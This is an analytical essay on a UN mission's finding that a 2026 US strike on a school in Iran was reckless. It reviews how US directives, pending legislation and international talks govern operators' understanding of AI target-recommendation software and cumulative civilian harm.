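On 17 September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the US strike on the school was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found no sign that the military had used the school. It concluded that the United States had failed to update its databases or confirm that the building was military. The mission considered this recklessness, not just negligence, because the US was "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object.

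Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* adds that, according to the mission, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without sufficiently verifying it. American officials speaking anonymously have focused on the old database record. Both accounts could be true, but even if the commander was there, the children were not lawful targets, and planners still had to weigh the danger to them.

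Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) describes the finding as intentional targeting of a school building. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded US forces meant to hit that building, rather than hitting it by accident while aiming at the base next door. People can aim at a building on purpose while wrongly believing it is a barracks, so President Trump's statement in June that nobody had purposefully attacked a girls' school is compatible with the mission's finding of recklessness.

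That finding depends on what people knew. The best public support for it is CNN's report of bypassed age warnings, though these warnings concerned possible targets in general. Suppose a commander knows that about 20 of 1,000 old records are wrong, but not which ones. The risk for any single building is about 2 percent, yet if she attacks all 1,000 she should expect to hit about 20 wrong targets. Her risk may seem small if each strike is judged separately, but by attacking the whole list she accepted a near certainty of hitting some wrong targets.

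Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for some unlawful attacks on civilians, while the treaty of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. American commanders have favoured the narrower view. In 2016, the general who presented the findings on the Kunduz hospital attack said that the term "war crime" usually refers to intentional acts. On that view, an attack can break the rules on precautions without being a crime, though the state can still be responsible for it.

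The White House said Iran was the only party to the war that had committed war crimes. The State Department dismissed the findings as not credible and pointed out that the administration had withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report and said its own investigation was continuing. None of these responses addresses what the reviewers knew about the age of the data. The mission is not a court and its report is not binding, but prosecutors could use its findings.

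### A directive for weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, contains some of the most detailed official requirements for what operators should understand. The current version (2023) requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give clear feedback on the system's status. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The armed services must train operators and commanders in what the system can and can't do under realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to defeat it. If the conditions change, someone must decide whether the system needs new tests.

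An officer trained to this standard would probably know about snow and tarpaulins. But the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and it defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. An analyst who reviews a target list in a headquarters doesn't easily fit that definition.

As a result, the directive can cover a function in one system but not the same function in another. If software inside an armed drone points out a truck to the crew as a possible target, the directive covers the software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. If Maven points out the same truck to a staff officer, who then sends its coordinates to a separate aircraft, the directive covers at most the aircraft's weapon and not Maven. The staff officer may still need exactly the same knowledge as the drone's crew.

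Even for weapons, the directive mainly addresses "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. At Minab, commanders apparently attacked the building they meant to attack but believed it was something else, so it isn't obvious that the strike fits this definition. The directive also doesn't require operators to learn which objects a system did not point out.

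Other rules also apply to decision support, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The law of war covers every attack. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive reproduces, require relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of AI capabilities in general, but they don't describe what an analyst's screen should show or what her training should include.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would remove the odd difference between the drone crew and the staff officer. It would also raise the question of where the chain begins, since an email program can also carry coordinates. A rule for any software that selects, ranks or merges potential targets would be easier to apply.

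### New American rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but there appears to be no public report that the update has been released. The memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum to teach relevant national-security staff about AI's capabilities and limitations. The curriculum could matter more for Maven's users than the directive, because it isn't restricted to weapons.

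The memorandum requires AI that people can control, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. For a target filter, monitoring outcomes should include finding which real targets it missed and which records it got wrong. The Pentagon won't find these errors if it monitors only whether the software is running and how many targets it produces.

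The Pentagon changed its doctrine for the whole targeting process in April. The new version isn't public, but Bloomberg reviewed it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine anticipates a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible. This shift would increase the need for training because, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, monitoring an action that software has started is harder than deciding to start one.

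A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. The official also said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, in most cases after senior officials approve them.

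Congress may go further. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Liang. It would require human supervision, ways to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, and it would set up a database of failures and near misses. A separate section would have the Pentagon study whether AI weakens essential military skills. Investigators would benefit most from the records, which could show what was on an officer's screen before she approved a strike. The provisions cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to target-listing software, depending on the final definitions.

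The Pentagon office that would check how these systems perform faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). That version has a less detailed section on autonomy and leaves more to the Pentagon. The two chambers were still negotiating the final text in early December (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*), so none of this is law yet.

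### What states have promised, and what they refused

The clearest international statement about operators' understanding is the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It expressly includes decision-support systems. Endorsing states undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

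This promise fits the problem better than Directive 3000.09 does, but the Declaration has no inspectors or penalties. It also relies on training, which can't help an officer much if the screen doesn't show how old a record is or which records a symbol is based on.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 its expert group agreed that states should give operators appropriate training and instructions. That year the United States and several allies also submitted draft articles that listed measures to reduce automation bias. But the talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the user of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit. An officer with a target list knows what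 she is about to hit but may not know why it is on the list.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the member states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 states had wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and that a proposal from seven countries for formal treaty negotiations failed because decisions need consensus. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections to the procedure forced several meetings to be cancelled.

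In earlier rounds, Russia argued against a treaty because it considers existing law sufficient. The United States also argued against one, saying that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and help commanders comply with the law, and that a fixed requirement of human control could rule out useful systems. The accuracy argument has some merit, since a person can also misidentify a truck. But it is at least as good a reason to test systems well as to leave the rules unchanged.

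The International Committee of the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, with limits on the rest. The second ban would make human understanding part of the legal test, but it would not automatically cover Maven, where people approve the targets. Separate informal UN exchanges in June 2026 dealt with military AI more broadly. In its briefing for them, Human Rights Watch warned that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are testing it.

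### When every approval is sound

A target-generating system could do harm even when an officer understands each target, checks it properly and correctly judges the strike to be lawful. This is the view of Yahli Shereshevsky, whose experiment found no automation bias among Israeli soldiers, and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Shereshevsky explains that the law of war doesn't oblige soldiers to attack every lawful target, and that armies often hold back for moral, practical or military reasons. Software that quickly produces large numbers of targets could weaken this restraint. Shereshevsky and Shany's earlier essay, *Programmed to Obey* (2025), also concerned the limits of law, in the debate over autonomous weapons.

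The law offers little guidance on total civilian deaths because it assesses proportionality attack by attack. If each strike on a lawful target is likely to kill one civilian, and that is not excessive for any of them, then 50 strikes will kill about 50 civilians and 1,000 strikes about 1,000. No officer approves the total. An officer could understand the situation, the options and the filter for every entry without ever having to decide whether the campaign should be this large. A commander who saw the cumulative expected deaths on a screen could at least consider that question, but the law sets no limit on the total.

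The argument's main weakness is a lack of evidence, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that it is theoretical. An army that attacked few targets in the past may have done so because it had few, not because it was holding back. The Israeli army, for example, had few targets in Gaza when its staff produced about 50 a year. A longer target list could even help civilians if commanders used it to replace a dangerous target with a safer one.

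To tell restraint from a scarcity of targets, researchers would need to know how many lawful targets commanders chose not to attack. Suppose commanders once declined 20 of 50 lawful targets and attacked 30. If they now decline 2,000 of 5,000, they attack 3,000, a hundred times as many, but are just as restrained about each one. If they decline only 250 of 5,000, they have become less restrained. Armies publish the number of targets they struck much more readily than the number they chose to spare.
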